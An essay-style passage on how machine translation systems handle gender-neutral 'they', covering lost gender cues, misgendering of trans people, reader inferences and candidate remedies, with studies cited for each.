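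Sometimes the rewriter changes more than gender. Another of their sentences, "Babası yine uçağını kaçırdı", can be translated as "His father missed his plane again". The Turkish makes the father's gender clear but not his child's, so the correct neutral version is "Their father missed his plane again". A rewriter that replaced every pronoun would write "Their father missed their plane again", which suggests that the whole family was due to fly.

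In testimony, gendered pronouns often help distinguish people. If a witness statement contains "She said that he had hit her", replacing every pronoun gives "They said that they had hit them". The reader can no longer tell who hit whom, and the sentence could even be a confession. If a system also neutralised nouns, "A man killed his former wife" would become "A person killed their former spouse", and someone collecting reports of violence against women would have no reason to include it.

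In a medical note, "they report pain" could refer to the patient or the family, and it gives a doctor no hint that pregnancy might be relevant. But "she" doesn't reliably show whether a patient can become pregnant either, since some women cannot and some men and non-binary people can. A note should state the relevant medical facts directly, whatever pronoun it uses.

In these cases the system applies neutral wording incorrectly, because it should keep a gender that the source expresses. Savoldi and colleagues found with mGeNTE that language models given the source text usually do keep it. However, each of those test sentences stands alone and contains its own gender cue. There is little evidence on how often systems lose a gender that an earlier sentence supplied, or on how often this causes harm.

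### When "they" misgenders someone

Rarrick and colleagues also include the Turkish sentence "Beyza akşam yemeğini bitiremedi", for which one correct translation is "Beyza wasn't able to finish their dinner". Beyza is usually a woman's name, but they treat names as giving no information about gender. Suppose Beyza is a trans woman and a coworker who knows she uses "she" wrote the sentence. Turkish has no gendered pronoun the coworker could have used. A system that neutralises only when there is no gender cue can therefore still misgender her.

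Some trans people object strongly to this use of "they". Scientific American's *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns* is a reply to the researchers Abigail Saguy and Julie Williams, who had proposed using "they" for everyone. Saguy and Williams argued that mentioning gender when it is irrelevant encourages discrimination, and cited experiments in which employers treated job candidates worse when they knew the candidates were women.

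The reply is by Alex Hanna, Nikki Stevens, Os Keyes and Maliha Ahmed, who describe themselves as a mix that includes queer and trans people. They argue that gender is an important part of many trans people's identity and that refusing to acknowledge it is harmful. In their view, women who have fought official obstacles to have their gender recognised would lose that recognition again. They also doubt that the proposal would reduce inequality, because Bengali has no gendered pronouns, yet its speakers ask extra questions to find out someone's gender, and women still face discrimination.

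The blogger jessothomson, who is non-binary and prefers "they", describes a conflict between the needs of trans women and non-binary people. Many trans women dress in a feminine way partly so others will recognise them as women, and "they" denies them that recognition. Using "they" only for people assumed to be trans is even more insulting. But jessothomson also dresses in a feminine way and does not want strangers to assume "she". The essay compares this to a room in which one disabled person needs bright light and another cannot tolerate it. It concludes that "they" should not be the default, because refusing to recognise trans women as women is part of a wider pattern of abuse.

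These accounts show why "they" can hurt, but not how many trans people would object to it in a machine translation. A law review article by McNamarah draws on interviews and collected accounts to describe how misgendering harms people's autonomy, dignity, privacy and sense of identity. It covers misgendering in general, so it doesn't show whether "they" does as much harm as a wrong "he".

Unlike a person who knows Beyza, a translation system has no information about her pronouns. If it writes "they" for everyone when the text gives no gender cue, it does not single out trans women. Researchers could check this by translating matched sentences about trans women and other women and comparing how often the system writes "they".

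Using "they" only until someone's pronouns are known is easier to defend. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) mentions two approaches. One, proposed for electronic health records, would choose a patient's pronouns according to their recorded gender identity. The other would use a neutral singular pronoun for everyone until they indicate a preference. A translation service could take the second approach by letting Beyza's colleague choose "she" once and remembering the choice.

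### What readers infer from "they"

The Turkish word for spouse has no gender, so a neutral translation of "Eşim doktor. Ankara'da çalışıyor" is "My spouse is a doctor. They work in Ankara." An English reader may conclude that the spouse is non-binary or that the writer is hiding the spouse's gender, though nothing in the Turkish implies either.

According to Kesan and Arnold, listeners make such inferences because they expect speakers to choose the pronoun that gives the relevant information. If a speaker uses "they", listeners may assume that the speaker doesn't know the person's gender or considers it irrelevant. Because gender usually matters in close relationships, they may also infer that the speaker and the person are not close. In research that Kesan and Arnold cite, people found singular "they" most natural for someone socially distant. A translation that uses "they" therefore probably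 misleads readers most in personal messages about partners, parents and friends, and least when the person is a doctor the writer doesn't know.

Whether readers would think that the spouse was non-binary probably depends on their experience, since people who know someone who goes by "they" have more reason to think so. In Ye and Arnold's second experiment, 21 percent of the students said they never heard or read "they" as a particular person's chosen pronoun, and 36 percent said they did so only occasionally.

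The photograph experiment with scholarship applicants gives a rough idea of what readers assume. Readers' choices split roughly evenly, which Jäggi and colleagues take as a sign that readers mostly interpreted "they" as neutral. But many readers chose someone who looked neither typically masculine nor typically feminine, probably more often than such people appear among real applicants. The photographs may have prompted readers to consider that option.

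Readers can also mistake a translator's wording for the author's. If a politician who opposes inclusive language gives a speech in Turkish, a neutral Italian translation might make it seem that the politician had carefully avoided masculine forms. Visible non-binary endings such as the schwa would give an even stronger false impression. No experiments appear to have tested whether readers of machine translations make this mistake.

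### Which remedies have evidence

The most tested approach is to neutralise only where the source has no gender cue. This preserves any gender the source states, but it does not make "they" clearly singular, and it cannot prevent the misgendering of Beyza. When Lund and colleagues created training data for grammar correction, they used "they" only where the text made clear that it referred to one person. A translation system could apply the same check to its output and repeat a noun wherever "they" was ambiguous.

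Translating whole documents should help a system find cues in earlier sentences, but the system may not use the extra text well. Hartmann tested GPT-5 on comments in which the meaning of "they" depended on the rest of the online discussion. Both versions that could open the discussion did worse than one that could not. GPT-5 often opened discussions it did not need, and was less accurate when it opened them. The experiment tested whether GPT-5 could tell singular "they" from plural, not whether it could remember someone's gender, and newer models may do better.

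If users could set each person's pronouns, they could choose "she" for Beyza and leave a stranger's gender open. Vanmassenhove and colleagues left this for later work. Apple's system for linking gendered words to people can already offer a separate choice for each person, but only between masculine and feminine forms. Users would also need to know the person's pronouns.

A visible notice could correct several false impressions. It might read, "The original does not specify this person's gender. 'They' refers to one person." The closest evidence comes from Arnold and colleagues, who found that announcing that Alex used "they" raised the share of singular readings by about 25 percentage points, on average, in stories about two people. Half or more of the answers were still plural. The announcement was also about Alex's own pronouns, so the result does not show how readers would respond to a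 notice that the original left gender open.

No study appears to have tested such a notice in a translation service. The user study in *What the Harm?* measured editing effort, not whether people noticed that the source did not specify gender. A notice beside the translation on the website would also reach only some readers, because when a user copies the text into an email, the recipient sees only "they".
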